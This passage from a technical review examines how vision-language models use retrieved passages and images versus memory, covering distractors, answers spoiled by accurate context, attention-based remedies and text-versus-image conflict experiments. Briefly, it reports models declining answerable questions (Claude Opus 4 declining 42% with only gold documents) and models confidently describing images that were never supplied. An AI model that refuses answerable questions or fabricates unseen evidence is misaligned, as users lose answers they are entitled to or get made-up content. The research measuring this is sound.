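When a model has only distractors, it should nearly always decline to answer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered anyway in 86% of cases, GPT-5 in 39% and Claude Opus 4 in 12%. But Claude Opus 4 also declined 42% of the time when it had only gold documents, which accounts for most of its low score there. Excessive caution can therefore also limit how much a model gains from retrieved documents.

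Stricter prompts don't solve this. With the strictest wording, Mistral Small 3.1 declined 98% of questions that had only distractors, up from 58% without the instruction. But the same wording cut its accuracy from 57.7% to 9.2% when the gold documents were present too. Adding distractors also greatly reduced accuracy, with Ovis2-16B falling from 59.8% with one distractor beside the gold documents to 35.9% with ten. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

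The developers also compared 530 questions with gold text to 266 with gold images, both with distractors. Claude Opus 4 answered 81–84% of the first group correctly but only 19–35% of the second, depending on the kind of distractor. The developers attribute the weak image results to a bias towards language, in which misleading text overrides a correct picture. The results for Mistral Small 3.1 don't fit this explanation well. With gold images, it scored only 3.8% when all the distractors were images and 1.1% with text distractors, so nearly all of the collapse happened without misleading text. As in WebQA, the two groups of questions are unmatched, and they come largely from different datasets.

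### What an average gain hides

A gain is the difference between the errors that documents correct and the right answers that they spoil. If $c$ is the share of closed-book errors corrected and $s$ the share of right closed-book answers spoiled, then

$$G = c\,(1 - A_0) - s\,A_0.$$

Two models can gain the same accuracy from retrieved documents yet rely on them to very different degrees. For example, two models might both answer 70% of questions correctly without documents. In the first, documents correct 40% of the wrong answers but make 10% of the right answers wrong, for a gain of 12 − 7 = 5 points. In the second, they correct a sixth of the wrong answers and make no right answers wrong, which is also a gain of 5 points. The documents changed whether the answer was right on 19% of questions for the first model and 5% for the second.

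GPT-4o's average accuracy on MRAG-Bench rose with retrieved images, but on questions about objects with missing parts, a gold image lowered its accuracy from 47.62% to 30.95%. People improved from 58.82% to 83.33% on the same questions.

In *M4-RAG*, Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues separately measured how often retrieved Wikipedia passages corrected a model's wrong answers and how often they made right answers wrong. They tested 11 open-weight VLMs with 3 to 72 billion parameters on more than 80,000 multiple-choice questions in 42 languages about photos of food, places, traditions and other subjects. When the passages had little relevance, models kept only 40–60% of the answers they had got right without them. With highly relevant passages, they kept 95–100% and corrected 80–90% of their errors.

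Retrieval helped small models most, while the largest models were at least as accurate without it. With retrieved documents, large models generally kept more of their right answers but corrected fewer of their errors. Anugraha and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on memory, which agrees with the text-only results of Longpre and colleagues and of Fouilhé and colleagues.

The shrinking gain is weak evidence for this conclusion, because it can happen even if every model treats documents the same way. Suppose documents always correct 40% of errors and spoil 10% of right answers. The gain is then 15 points for a model that starts at 50%, and zero for one that starts at 80%. The rates of correction and spoiling, measured separately, are better evidence, but they can also differ between models that treat documents the same way. A large model's remaining errors are on harder questions,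 which may be harder to correct even with a good passage. More of a small model's right answers are lucky guesses, which change easily.

Accuracy also depends on how the search is done. When Anugraha and colleagues searched with a written description of the photo instead of the photo itself, accuracy fell below the level reached without retrieved documents.

Language also had a large effect. The researchers translated the oracle passages from English into the language of each question without changing their content. In languages with few resources for training models, accuracy fell by as much as 32.4 points (Qwen2.5-VL-32B on one of the two datasets). Translating only the instructions usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points in well-resourced languages and by more in others. The models' memories were the same in every condition, so they probably had trouble using evidence that wasn't in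 English. A researcher who saw only the low accuracy with translated passages could wrongly conclude that the models favored memory.

### Text, page images or both

A system that answers questions about reports or manuals can give the model each page as extracted text, an image, or both. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) compared the three using two OpenAI and two Google models. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy in percent, given only the gold pages. MMLongBench-Doc is a public set of long PDFs, and the support articles come from a company's internal knowledge base.

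| Documents | Text | Page images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 55.9 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| Support articles | 63.9 | 67.7 | 73.3 |

All four models did better with page images than with text on both sets. Supplying both formats sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Given whole documents from MMLongBench-Doc, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.0% with images alone and 62.3% with images and extracted text. On 19–25% of questions, a model answered correctly with one format alone but not with the other, so the average difference of about 10 points understates how often the format affects whether an answer is right.

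Text extraction can lose screenshots, diagrams and layout, and about 94% of the questions on the support articles need visual evidence or a combination of text and visuals. The images therefore probably contained more of the answer than the extracted text did. Pottanigari and colleagues did not report a closed-book condition, so their results don't measure how much the models relied on memory.

*Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) compared answers based on retrieved slide images with answers based on GPT-5's summaries of those slides. GPT-5 also judged the answers, and preferred those based on the original slides 61% of the time, averaged over six models. This is consistent with summaries losing detail. But the study used only 40 questions, all about one company's earnings calls. The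 two systems also used different retrievers, and the image system ranked relevant documents higher, so better search could explain part of its advantage.

Images can also make the same information harder to use. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words for visible things in multiple-choice questions, such as "cards", with pictures of them. All 42 models lost accuracy, from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. The loss was much smaller when the researchers used images of the written words instead, so most of the difficulty was in recognising the pictured things. Misreading images can therefore reduce the gain from retrieved photos and inflate the PPR for images.

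### Taking the image away

Several researchers have tested whether models notice when the image a question is about has been removed. The image is part of the question, not a retrieved document, but these tests still show what models do without the evidence they need.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

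They also divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, a ratio built like the Parametric Proxy Rate in the WebQA study. Across four models and six benchmarks, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. A model can answer correctly without having memorized the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answers, since it had never processed an X-ray.

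How much accuracy falls without retrieved documents depends heavily on the benchmark. On VC-VQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 2.2% when Ma and colleagues gave it only the question. The questions describe people and things by appearance without naming them, so the model has little to base a guess on.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training does little to discourage answers that ignore the image. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average training loss is

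$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer and $I$ is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the wording usually gives the answer away, this difference is close to zero, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. The same reasoning should apply to a retrieved document in place of the image. It would fit the finding by Longpre and colleagues that models trained with less relevant passages ignore passages more.

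Ahmed and colleagues tested 10 VLMs with a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another patient's scan), and a wrong image from a different field. The unmodified models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45–88% of cases. Training that included examples where the right response was to decline reduced this to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures were on wrong images from the same field, which are the closest to what a search engine returns by mistake. The training also led one model to wrongly decline between 3.5% and 25% of valid questions, depending on the training run.

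### When the search misses the image

A model can only use an image that the search has found. In *MiMIC*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested retrievers on WebQA+, a version of WebQA in which half of the images have no caption. Each retriever searched a single collection of text and images. The table gives the percentage of gold sources that appeared in the top 20 results.

| Retriever | Text questions | Image questions |
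|---|---|---|
| VISTA, with a substitute image encoder | 82.9 | 5.1 |
| Marvel-ANCE | 80.8 | 50.2 |
| MiMIC-ANCE | 80.2 | 59.4 |

VISTA's 5.1% is misleadingly low because Li and colleagues had replaced its usual image encoder to match the other systems. With the original encoder, recall across text and image questions combined rose from 43.5% to 62.9%, while recall for text stayed about the same. This implies that VISTA found somewhat over 40% of the gold images. All three retrievers still found text much more reliably than images.

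Captions are a large part of the reason. When Li and colleagues removed every caption from an image-only collection, a Marvel retriever trained on the original WebQA found less than 10% of the gold images in its top 100 results. Chang and colleagues had instead found higher recall for image questions on the original WebQA, but their images had captions and they counted the top 2,000 results.

This difference in search can be mistaken for a difference in how models use text and images. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly when the search finds the gold source and 20% when it doesn't, whether the source is text or an image. If the search finds 80% of gold passages but only 50% of gold images, the model will answer 52% of text questions and 40% of image questions correctly. It will also have to rely on memory more often for image questions, even though it uses text and images in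 the same way.

Failed searches can also make a model less accurate than it is from memory alone, because they bring in distractors. In *CrossModalQA*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 1,863 questions that each require several pieces of text and visual evidence. When retrieval found only part of the evidence and added distractors, existing systems could score below a model with no documents. Supplying all the text and images improved accuracy more than switching to a larger answering model did.

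## When accurate retrieved text turns a right answer wrong

Retrieval can raise a model's average accuracy even though the documents turn some of its right answers wrong. Several research groups have therefore compared a model's answers to each question with and without documents. They find that models get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without documents, even when the prompt contains the correct information. The groups disagree about the cause, with some blaming too little attention to the image and others too little use of the text.

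### Answers kept and answers repaired

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without documents. With documents, it gets 120 of those 600 wrong but corrects 120 of its 400 wrong answers. Accuracy stays at 60%, although 240 answers have switched between right and wrong. A method that corrected the same 120 answers without losing any right ones would reach 72%.

*The Cost of Context* (Jung and Wang, 2026) tested SkySenseGPT, a VLM for satellite images, on identifying the type of land in a picture. Adding five Wikipedia paragraphs, one of them about the correct type, lowered accuracy only from 68.9% to 65.7%. But about 31% of all answers switched between right and wrong. The model corrected 45% of its wrong answers and got 25% of its originally right answers wrong.

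Jung and Wang call the losses "recorruption", which they define as a model abandoning a correct answer after receiving context that includes an accurate document.

Some answers would switch whatever the added text contained, because any change to the prompt can alter the answer when a model is nearly undecided. Another of Jung and Wang's tests suggests how common this is. Qwen2.5-VL wrote a short story about a person in a photo, and the answer was right if its pronouns matched the person's labelled gender. The added text was a gender-neutral Wikipedia introduction to the person's profession. Adding it turned 5.4% of the right answers wrong and 26.6% of the wrong answers right, which lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and raised it by 4.0. The text can't have supplied the corrections, since it had no information about the person's gender. Jung and Wang attribute the losses to occupational stereotypes,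 but we would also expect nearly equal losses and gains if the extra text merely switched answers the model was nearly undecided about.

### Chest X-rays

In Jung and Wang's medical test, two VLMs made for medical images, MedGemma-4B and CheXagent-8B, had to give the main findings of a chest X-ray. In the retrieval condition, each model also received five radiology reports. The third was the report for that X-ray, and the other four were similar reports that a search had found for other X-rays.

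The score compares the findings in the model's answer with those in the true report. It runs from 0 to 1, and an answer can be partly right. This matters for the two rates that Jung and Wang report. Their main text describes the rates as shares of answers that changed, but their appendix defines them as average points gained or lost. If $S_B(i)$ is the score on X-ray $i$ without reports and $S_R(i)$ the score with them, then

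$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\sum_i \max(0,\, S_R(i) - S_B(i))}{\text{number of X-rays with } S_B(i) < 1},$$

$$\text{degradation rate} = \frac{\sum_i \max(0,\, S_B(i) - S_R(i))}{\text{number of X-rays with } S_B(i) > 0}.$$

A degradation rate of 10% could mean that a tenth of the answers collapsed completely or that every answer got slightly worse.

With the reports, MedGemma's average score rose from 63.8% to 66.3%, while CheXagent's fell from 65.5% to 64.6%. MedGemma had a correction rate of 28.0% and a degradation rate of 13.6%. CheXagent's rates were 15.9% and 10.4%, respectively.

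Jung and Wang call this an oracle condition, but four of the five reports describe a different X-ray, and the models may well have copied from them. The wording of the answers overlapped most with the end of the retrieved text, although the right report was in the middle. Accuracy was also highest when the relevant evidence appeared only in the last fifth of the text. Jung and Wang conclude that many right answers are coincidences, in which the model copies the end of the text and it happens to be correct. The same copying would explain many of the losses, even if the model processes the X-ray properly.

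The prompt told the model to refer to the context when describing the image, which may have encouraged copying. But a stricter prompt, which warned that the text contained distractors and told the model to trust the X-ray, hardly helped. MedGemma's degradation rate rose slightly to 14.1%, and CheXagent's fell slightly to 9.8%.

### Less attention to the picture

Jung and Wang attribute these errors to the text making the model partly blind to the image. Their evidence comes from attention, the operation by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. The model computes a score for each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

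Attention weights add up to 1, so extra text lowers the image's share even if nothing else changes. If a prompt has 256 image tokens and 44 question tokens, all with equal scores, the image gets 85% of the attention. Adding 700 document tokens with the same scores lowers that to 26%.

Jung and Wang acknowledge this, so they also measure how concentrated the remaining image attention is. They take the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first word of its answer, and rescale its weights on the image tokens so that these add up to 1. If $\hat{A}_i$ is the rescaled weight on image token $i$ and $N$ the number of image tokens, the sharpness is

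$$S_{vis} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i \hat{A}_i \log \hat{A}_i}{\log N}.$$

Sharpness is 0 if attention is spread evenly over the image and 1 if it is all on one token. With 256 image tokens, attention spread evenly over 16 of them gives 0.5. Adding text doesn't automatically lower sharpness, so the drop that Jung and Wang found in MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reflects a change in how the models spread their attention over the image.

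However, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the image's share of attention and the sharpness did not differ significantly between questions that the model got right with retrieval and questions on which retrieval spoiled the answer. Jung and Wang infer that the model is effectively blind to the image in both cases and is sometimes right by luck. We could equally infer that lower image attention does little harm. Either way, lower image attention can't explain why retrieval spoiled some answers and not others.

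In *When RAG Hurts*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern, which they call attention distraction. They used three sets of photo questions whose answers require outside knowledge. OK-VQA covers mostly common knowledge, while E-VQA and InfoSeek require encyclopedic facts about things such as a pictured plant or building. On OK-VQA, adding a relevant passage lowered attention to image tokens by 12.1–41.1%, depending on the model.

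They also found that the remaining attention shifted from the part of the photo the question was about to the background. To see this, they first had to filter out "sink" tokens, which attract a lot of attention whatever the question is. Their evidence for the shift is mostly example heatmaps, so it is weaker than the evidence for the overall drop.

### Repeating the question

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, MAD-RAG, changes how the model processes the prompt without any training. Their ordinary prompts contain the image, then the question, then the retrieved text. A token can only attend to tokens before it, so the model processes the question without any information from the text. MAD-RAG places one copy of the question after the image and a second copy after the text. The first copy can draw on the image but not on the documents, while the second can draw on everything. In every layer, the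 method then replaces the attention output of the second copy, $O(Q_C)$, with a mixture of the two:

$$\hat{O}(Q_C) = \alpha\, O(Q_I) + (1-\alpha)\, O(Q_C),$$

where $O(Q_I)$ is the output of the first copy and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5.

Compared with ordinary retrieval, MAD-RAG raised accuracy by up to 4.76 points on OK-VQA, 9.20 on E-VQA and 6.18 on InfoSeek. All three maximum gains came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only 1.1, 1.1 and 2.7 points, although the newer Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.2, 6.4 and 3.3.

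Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on OK-VQA, with these accuracies in percent:

| Order of the prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question, text | 65.46 | 63.80 |
| Image, text, question | 68.17 | 61.92 |
| Image, question, text, question | 69.65 | 63.85 |
| The same, with mixed attention | 70.22 | 64.91 |

For LLaVA, repeating the question accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.8-point gain. Just moving the question to the end adds 2.7 points, even though this puts it further from the image, so much of LLaVA's problem seems to have been where the question was placed. For Qwen, nearly all of the small gain comes from mixing the attention, which fits Zhao and colleagues' diagnosis better.

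They also sorted the questions by whether LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered correctly without documents and with ordinary retrieval. Where retrieval had turned a right answer wrong, MAD-RAG restored the right answer in 74.7% of cases on OK-VQA, 70.2% on E-VQA and 44.4% on InfoSeek. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the model had answered every question in this group wrong with ordinary retrieval, so its score could only rise.

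Restoring answers that the retrieved text had spoiled can't explain all of MAD-RAG's improvement. Without documents, LLaVA answered only 8.0% of the InfoSeek questions correctly, so restoring 44.4% of the spoiled answers would add at most 3.6 points, while the total gain was 6.2. The rest must come from questions that the model got wrong both with and without documents, so MAD-RAG also helps the model use the retrieved text.

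A much simpler method, context-aware decoding, did nearly as well as MAD-RAG on OK-VQA, where the models' memory is already good. It combines the model's word probabilities with and without documents. It normally pushes the answer away from memory, but Zhao and colleagues set its weight to −0.2, which in the usual formula adds back some of the closed-book prediction. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 65.5% to 68.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 63.8% to 65.5%, the latter slightly above MAD-RAG's 64.9%. On InfoSeek, where memory is poor, it lowered both models' accuracy. So part of MAD-RAG's gain on OK-VQA could come from giving the closed-book answer more weight, whether or not the model also uses the image better.

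MAD-RAG also gets some questions wrong that ordinary retrieval gets right. Zhao and colleagues found that in these cases the model's attention often missed the relevant part of the photo even without documents. When they removed the image from some of these prompts, the model still answered correctly from the text. Restoring attention to the image helps only if the model was attending to the right part of it before the documents were added.

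### Moving attention towards the text

An, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation*, reach the opposite diagnosis. On multiple-choice questions from InfoSeek, LLaVA-1.5 scored 39.2% from memory and 65.5% with gold text. The researchers expected a score near 100% with gold text and blame the shortfall on memory, because the model's memorization ratio was still 46.9%.

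Their method, KCM, also needs no training. It compares how much each attention head attends to an average image token and to an average text token. It lowers the scores of image tokens in heads that attend more to the image, and raises the scores of text tokens in heads that attend more to the text. It then switches off a random 30% of the neurons in the feed-forward part of the last layer, where An and colleagues expect stored knowledge to interfere. Next, it adds predictions computed directly from the text tokens to the model's usual prediction. It combines the result with the prediction the unmodified model makes without documents, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

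With gold text, KCM raised accuracy from 65.5% to 71.2% and lowered the memorization ratio to 39.7%. With the top search result instead, it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 58.7%. These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail because they attend too little to the image. But KCM's last step brings the closed-book answer back in, so the gains don't all come from favouring the text.

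An earlier method, ALFAR, from *Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models*, shifts attention from the image to relevant text and then balances memory against context in the output. Zhao and colleagues tested it alongside MAD-RAG. ALFAR slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on OK-VQA and E-VQA, and reduced it from 44.0% to 38.7% on InfoSeek. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek, ALFAR raised accuracy from 45.7% to 48.1%, and MAD-RAG raised it to 48.4%. Moving attention towards the text therefore helped this model almost as much as moving it towards the image did on the same questions. This makes the total attention on the image unlikely to be the main cause of the model's errors, and the gains may come from other changes the two methods make.

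### Writing out what the model remembers

*CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the model explicitly compare its memory with the retrieved passages. As in Xie and colleagues' text-only experiments, the model first answers without documents and writes out background knowledge that supports its answer. CC-VQA adds this text to the retrieved passages. For every passage, the model then describes which visible features of the photo are relevant to the passage's conclusion, and it summarises where the passages conflict. If two passages lead to different names for a mushroom, for example, the model might note in its summary that the shape of the stem is the detail to check.

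CC-VQA also reduces the influence of irrelevant sentences. Another network scores each sentence for relevance to the photo and the question, and CC-VQA compresses the position numbers of the low-scoring ones. While the model writes its final answer, CC-VQA adjusts the balance between the model's predictions with and without the passages, based on how much the two sets of predictions conflict.

Hong and colleagues used ordinary search results, so their main test isn't limited to accurate text. On 10,000 InfoSeek questions, the share of answers that retrieval corrected rose from 16.8% with ordinary retrieval to 18.6% with CC-VQA, and the share it made wrong fell from 10.5% to 7.7%. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because the paper describes the second share both as a share of previously right answers and as the proportion of new errors. If both shares were out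 of all questions, ordinary retrieval would have added only about 6 points of accuracy, but the paper reports a rise from 23.7% to 41.8% on the full validation set.

Accuracy on these questions rose from 41.4% to 45.0%, and the written comparison alone accounts for 1.9 of those 3.6 points. When Hong and colleagues ensured that the three retrieved sections included the gold section, the gain was much larger, from 55.3% to 66.5%. With ordinary retrieval, many questions went unanswered even when the gold section was in the prompt. Length may be one reason, as each retrieved passage had 107 sentences on average. These errors look more like failures to find the relevant sentence than rejections of it.

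### Whether attention weights show the cause

A token can have a large attention weight without supplying the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the retrieved words with the highest weights were mostly function words, digits and irrelevant terms. A token can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing other tokens that the model uses later.

A better test is to block particular connections in the model and check whether the answer changes. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this with irrelevant images instead of retrieved text. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about one picture, then repeated the question with five other pictures added to the prompt. The added pictures turned 2,323 of 6,441 right answers (36%) wrong. They then blocked attention to these pictures in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28.

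Blocking the direct connection from the added pictures to the last token, which produces the answer, corrected only 3% of the spoiled answers. Blocking the pictures' connections to all text tokens corrected 47% and spoiled only 5% of the answers that had stayed right. Most of the harm that blocking could undo had therefore passed through other text tokens, such as those in the question.

This casts doubt on attention measurements taken only at the last token, like Jung and Wang's. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, the last token's attention to images hardly changed, rising from 3.6% to 5.1%, while more than a third of the right answers were lost. But retrieved text could act by a different route. In Zhao and colleagues' ordinary prompts, the question comes before the documents, so the documents can't affect the question tokens and could only act through later tokens, such as the closing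 instructions.

Huynh and colleagues also replaced the added pictures with black images of the same size. Across three models, adding five real pictures lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, while adding five black ones lowered it by 3.2, so about a quarter of the loss came from the longer prompt. A similar control for retrieved text would use meaningless passages of the same length.

Jung and Wang's comparison of remedies gives further evidence about the cause. Their method, BAIR, first runs the model without documents to measure its normal image attention. It then moves the image attention in the full prompt back towards that level and reduces unusually high scores for text near the beginning or end of the prompt. MS-PoE, an older method, only changes how the model represents token positions, so that text in the middle of a long prompt is easier to use. The table shows the results on chest X-rays,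 in percent.

| Method | MedGemma score | Correction | Degradation | CheXagent score | Correction | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 63.8 | – | – | 65.5 | – | – |
| Five reports | 66.3 | 28.0 | 13.6 | 64.6 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| With MS-PoE | 67.2 | 20.7 | 7.9 | 66.5 | 14.2 | 6.6 |
| With MAD-RAG | 68.0 | 24.6 | 9.0 | 64.8 | 16.2 | 10.2 |
| With BAIR | 68.3 | 24.3 | 8.4 | 66.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 |

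MS-PoE reduced degradation about as much as BAIR did, although Jung and Wang report that it didn't restore the amount or sharpness of image attention. Most of this harm can therefore be prevented without restoring image attention. MAD-RAG, which does increase image attention, barely changed CheXagent's results. Wherever a method clearly reduced degradation, it also reduced correction. This suggests that these methods work partly by making the reports less influential, whether they help or hurt.

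### Too much reliance on the text, or too little use of the image

If a passage contains the right answer and nothing misleading, relying on it too much can't produce a wrong answer, so any error must have another cause, such as the model picking the wrong detail from the passage. But much of the "accurate" text in these studies doesn't meet both conditions. The chest X-ray prompts contained four reports about other X-rays. For OK-VQA, Zhao and colleagues took passages from an existing dataset that counts a passage as supporting an answer if it contains the answer's exact words.

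One OK-VQA question asks what it is called when a player misses the ball in the pictured game. The game is baseball and the answer is "strike". A passage about bowling could also contain the word "strike" and so count as accurate. If a model then answered "gutter ball", we could correctly say either that it relied too much on the passage or that it failed to use the photo. To tell these problems apart, we could add the word "baseball" to the question. If the model then answered correctly, its problem was probably in recognising the game or in using what it had recognised. If it still answered "gutter ball", the passage was overriding information stated in the question.

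The evidence so far most often suggests that models have trouble finding the relevant part of a long prompt. The models copied from the end of the retrieved text, LLaVA improved when the question came after the text, and CC-VQA helped most when the right section was among the passages. But this can't be the whole explanation, at least when the distractors are images. Huynh and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which image to use recovered only 18% of the accuracy it had lost, while removing the other images after the model had chosen the right one recovered all of it.

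These losses also don't show that the models are too faithful to the context. When a model changes a right answer that the gold document supports to a wrong one, the new answer is unfaithful to that document. It may be faithful to a distractor, but researchers would have to compare each new wrong answer with the other documents in the prompt to find out.

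## The same passage given as text or as an image

A retrieval system can give a model a passage as text or as an image of that text, such as a screenshot. *RAGOCR* (2026) describes a method that renders retrieved passages as images to use fewer tokens, since a visual token can carry more of a passage than a text token can. But if a model treats the two forms differently, the choice of form also affects whether it answers from the passage or from memory. Lee and colleagues tested 13 VLMs for such a difference by giving them passages with the same wording in both forms.

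### How the conflicts are made

To create a conflict between a passage and a model's memory, researchers first need to find out what the model answers from memory. Lee and colleagues asked each question five times without a passage, in a multiple-choice format that included "none of the above". If the model chose that option, it had to give its own answer. They kept a question only if all five responses agreed, and treated the agreed answer as the parametric answer. This excludes questions that the model answers inconsistently, although a model can also make the same guess five times.

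The passages come from two datasets. NQ-Swap uses Longpre and colleagues' entity substitution to change only the answer in real passages. Human graders found 84% of Longpre and colleagues' passages fluent after one entity was swapped for another of the same type, compared with 98% of the originals. ConflictQA contains fluent passages that ChatGPT wrote for Xie and colleagues. One puts the capital of the Kingdom of France in Néma and mentions a royal palace there. With the answers hidden, the original and altered passages are identical in 97.9% of NQ-Swap pairs and in none of the ConflictQA pairs.

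Lee and colleagues always gave the model a passage that contradicted its memory. The passage was false when the model remembered the true answer and true when it remembered a wrong one, so a model that follows the passage is not always being misled. For the image condition, they drew the passage as black text on a white background, in lines up to 800 pixels wide. Preliminary checks with other font sizes and line widths gave similar results.

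The memory check leaves a different set of questions for each model. Of the 9,544 questions in ConflictQA, 1,198 remained for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4,049 for GPT-4o and 589 for the larger LLaVA model. Each model received its questions in both forms, so the comparison between text and image is fair, but comparisons between models are less fair.

### The following rate and the normalised gap

The prompt contained the passage, then the question, then a request to answer in one to five words. It didn't specify whether to answer from the passage or from general knowledge. Each model answered three times, and Lee and colleagues counted the passage as followed only if all three answers matched it, because a single match could be luck. The external-source following rate (EFR) is

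$$\mathrm{EFR}(x) = \frac{\text{questions on which all three answers match the passage}}{\text{questions kept}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt with the passage in a given form.

This strict rule can enlarge a difference. Suppose a model follows the passage with the same probability $p$ on every question and every attempt. Its following rate is then $p^3$, so rates of 21% and 53% correspond to probabilities of about 60% and 81%. The gap is 32 points when all three answers must follow the passage, but 21 points for a single answer. The rule also doesn't show whether, on the other questions, the model gave the remembered answer, a third answer, or different answers on different attempts.

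To compare models with very different following rates, Lee and colleagues use the normalised image-over-text gap. With $x_I$ for the prompt with the image and $x_T$ for the prompt with the text, it is

$$G = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{EFR}(x_I) - \mathrm{EFR}(x_T)}{\mathrm{EFR}(x_I) + \mathrm{EFR}(x_T)}.$$

$G$ is positive if the model follows images more and negative if it follows text more. Because $G$ depends only on the ratio of the two rates, it can make a small difference look large. A model that follows images 10% of the time and text 4% of the time has a $G$ of +42.86 (6/14). A model that follows images 50% of the time and text 20% of the time has the same $G$ (30/70). The raw gap is 6 percentage points for the first model and 30 for the second.

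### One passage against memory

The table gives both gaps for eight of the models. The raw gap divided by the normalised gap is the sum of the two rates of following, so we can also work out each rate, rounded here to whole percentages.

| Model | ConflictQA: $G$ | Raw gap | Text → image | NQ-Swap: $G$ | Raw gap | Text → image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.86 | +32.00 | 21 → 53 | +22.63 | +20.13 | 34 → 55 |
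| GPT-5.4 | +15.29 | +10.84 | 30 → 41 | +3.80 | +2.51 | 32 → 34 |
| GPT-4o | +9.75 | +11.63 | 54 → 65 | −14.74 | −7.55 | 29 → 22 |
| Qwen3-Omni | +1.64 | +2.82 | 85 → 87 | +12.98 | +15.16 | 51 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +4.09 | +6.96 | 82 → 89 | +3.80 | +5.35 | 68 → 73 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.27 | −2.37 | 94 → 92 | +3.44 | +4.60 | 65 → 69 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.34 | −9.00 | 89 → 80 | −9.75 | −10.16 | 57 → 47 |
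| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −9.17 | −15.54 | 93 → 77 | −34.17 | −29.21 | 57 → 28 |

On each dataset, 9 of the 13 models followed the passage more often when it was an image. Lee and colleagues call this a weak but pervasive preference for images. Claude's preference was stronger, and it followed the same ConflictQA passages two and a half times as often when they were images. GPT-4o's preference reversed between the datasets, and both LLaVA models followed text more often on every dataset.

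Most of the open-weight models have a $G$ close to zero on ConflictQA, partly because they already followed more than 80% of the passages when given as text, which left little room to improve. Some of the differences are also tiny, such as InternVL3-38B's raw gap of +0.81 points, which amounts to six questions out of 740. On NQ-Swap, where these models followed the text less often, several had larger gaps, including one of 15 points for Qwen3-Omni.

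The proprietary models differ from the others mainly in how rarely they followed false or unexpected text. Claude did so on 21% of the ConflictQA questions, while every open-weight model did so on more than 80%. One possible reason for Claude's large gap between text and images is that its training to resist doubtful claims in text doesn't fully carry over to text in images. In that case, Claude would follow images more often because this resistance is weaker, rather than because it finds images especially persuasive.

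A faithful model's answers should depend on what a passage states, but Claude's answers changed a great deal between the text and image versions of the same passage. Developers therefore can't use a faithfulness score from plain text to predict how the same model will treat screenshots or scanned pages.

### Two passages that disagree

Lee and colleagues also gave the models two passages at once, one as text and one as an image. Each passage supported a different wrong answer to a question the model could answer correctly from memory. They tested each pair both ways, swapping which passage was the image, so that a more convincing passage couldn't be mistaken for a preference for text or images. The table gives $G$ for both orders, with the raw gap in brackets.

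| Model | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, image first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.41 (+33.75) | +84.62 (+27.60) | +4.26 (+2.09) | +19.38 (+4.28) |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.80 (+0.78) | +63.37 (+26.18) | +4.38 (+1.32) | +6.92 (+1.55) |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38.24 (−33.23) | +79.25 (+70.77) | −55.51 (−30.89) | +10.94 (+6.42) |
| InternVL3-38B | −21.32 (−15.21) | +84.87 (+72.22) | −40.04 (−24.21) | +42.92 (+25.24) |
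| InternVL3-8B | −93.03 (−86.96) | +58.77 (+51.91) | −47.25 (−28.17) | +21.58 (+13.26) |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −95.45 (−87.76) | −94.86 (−87.92) | −78.76 (−36.81) | −75.67 (−35.35) |

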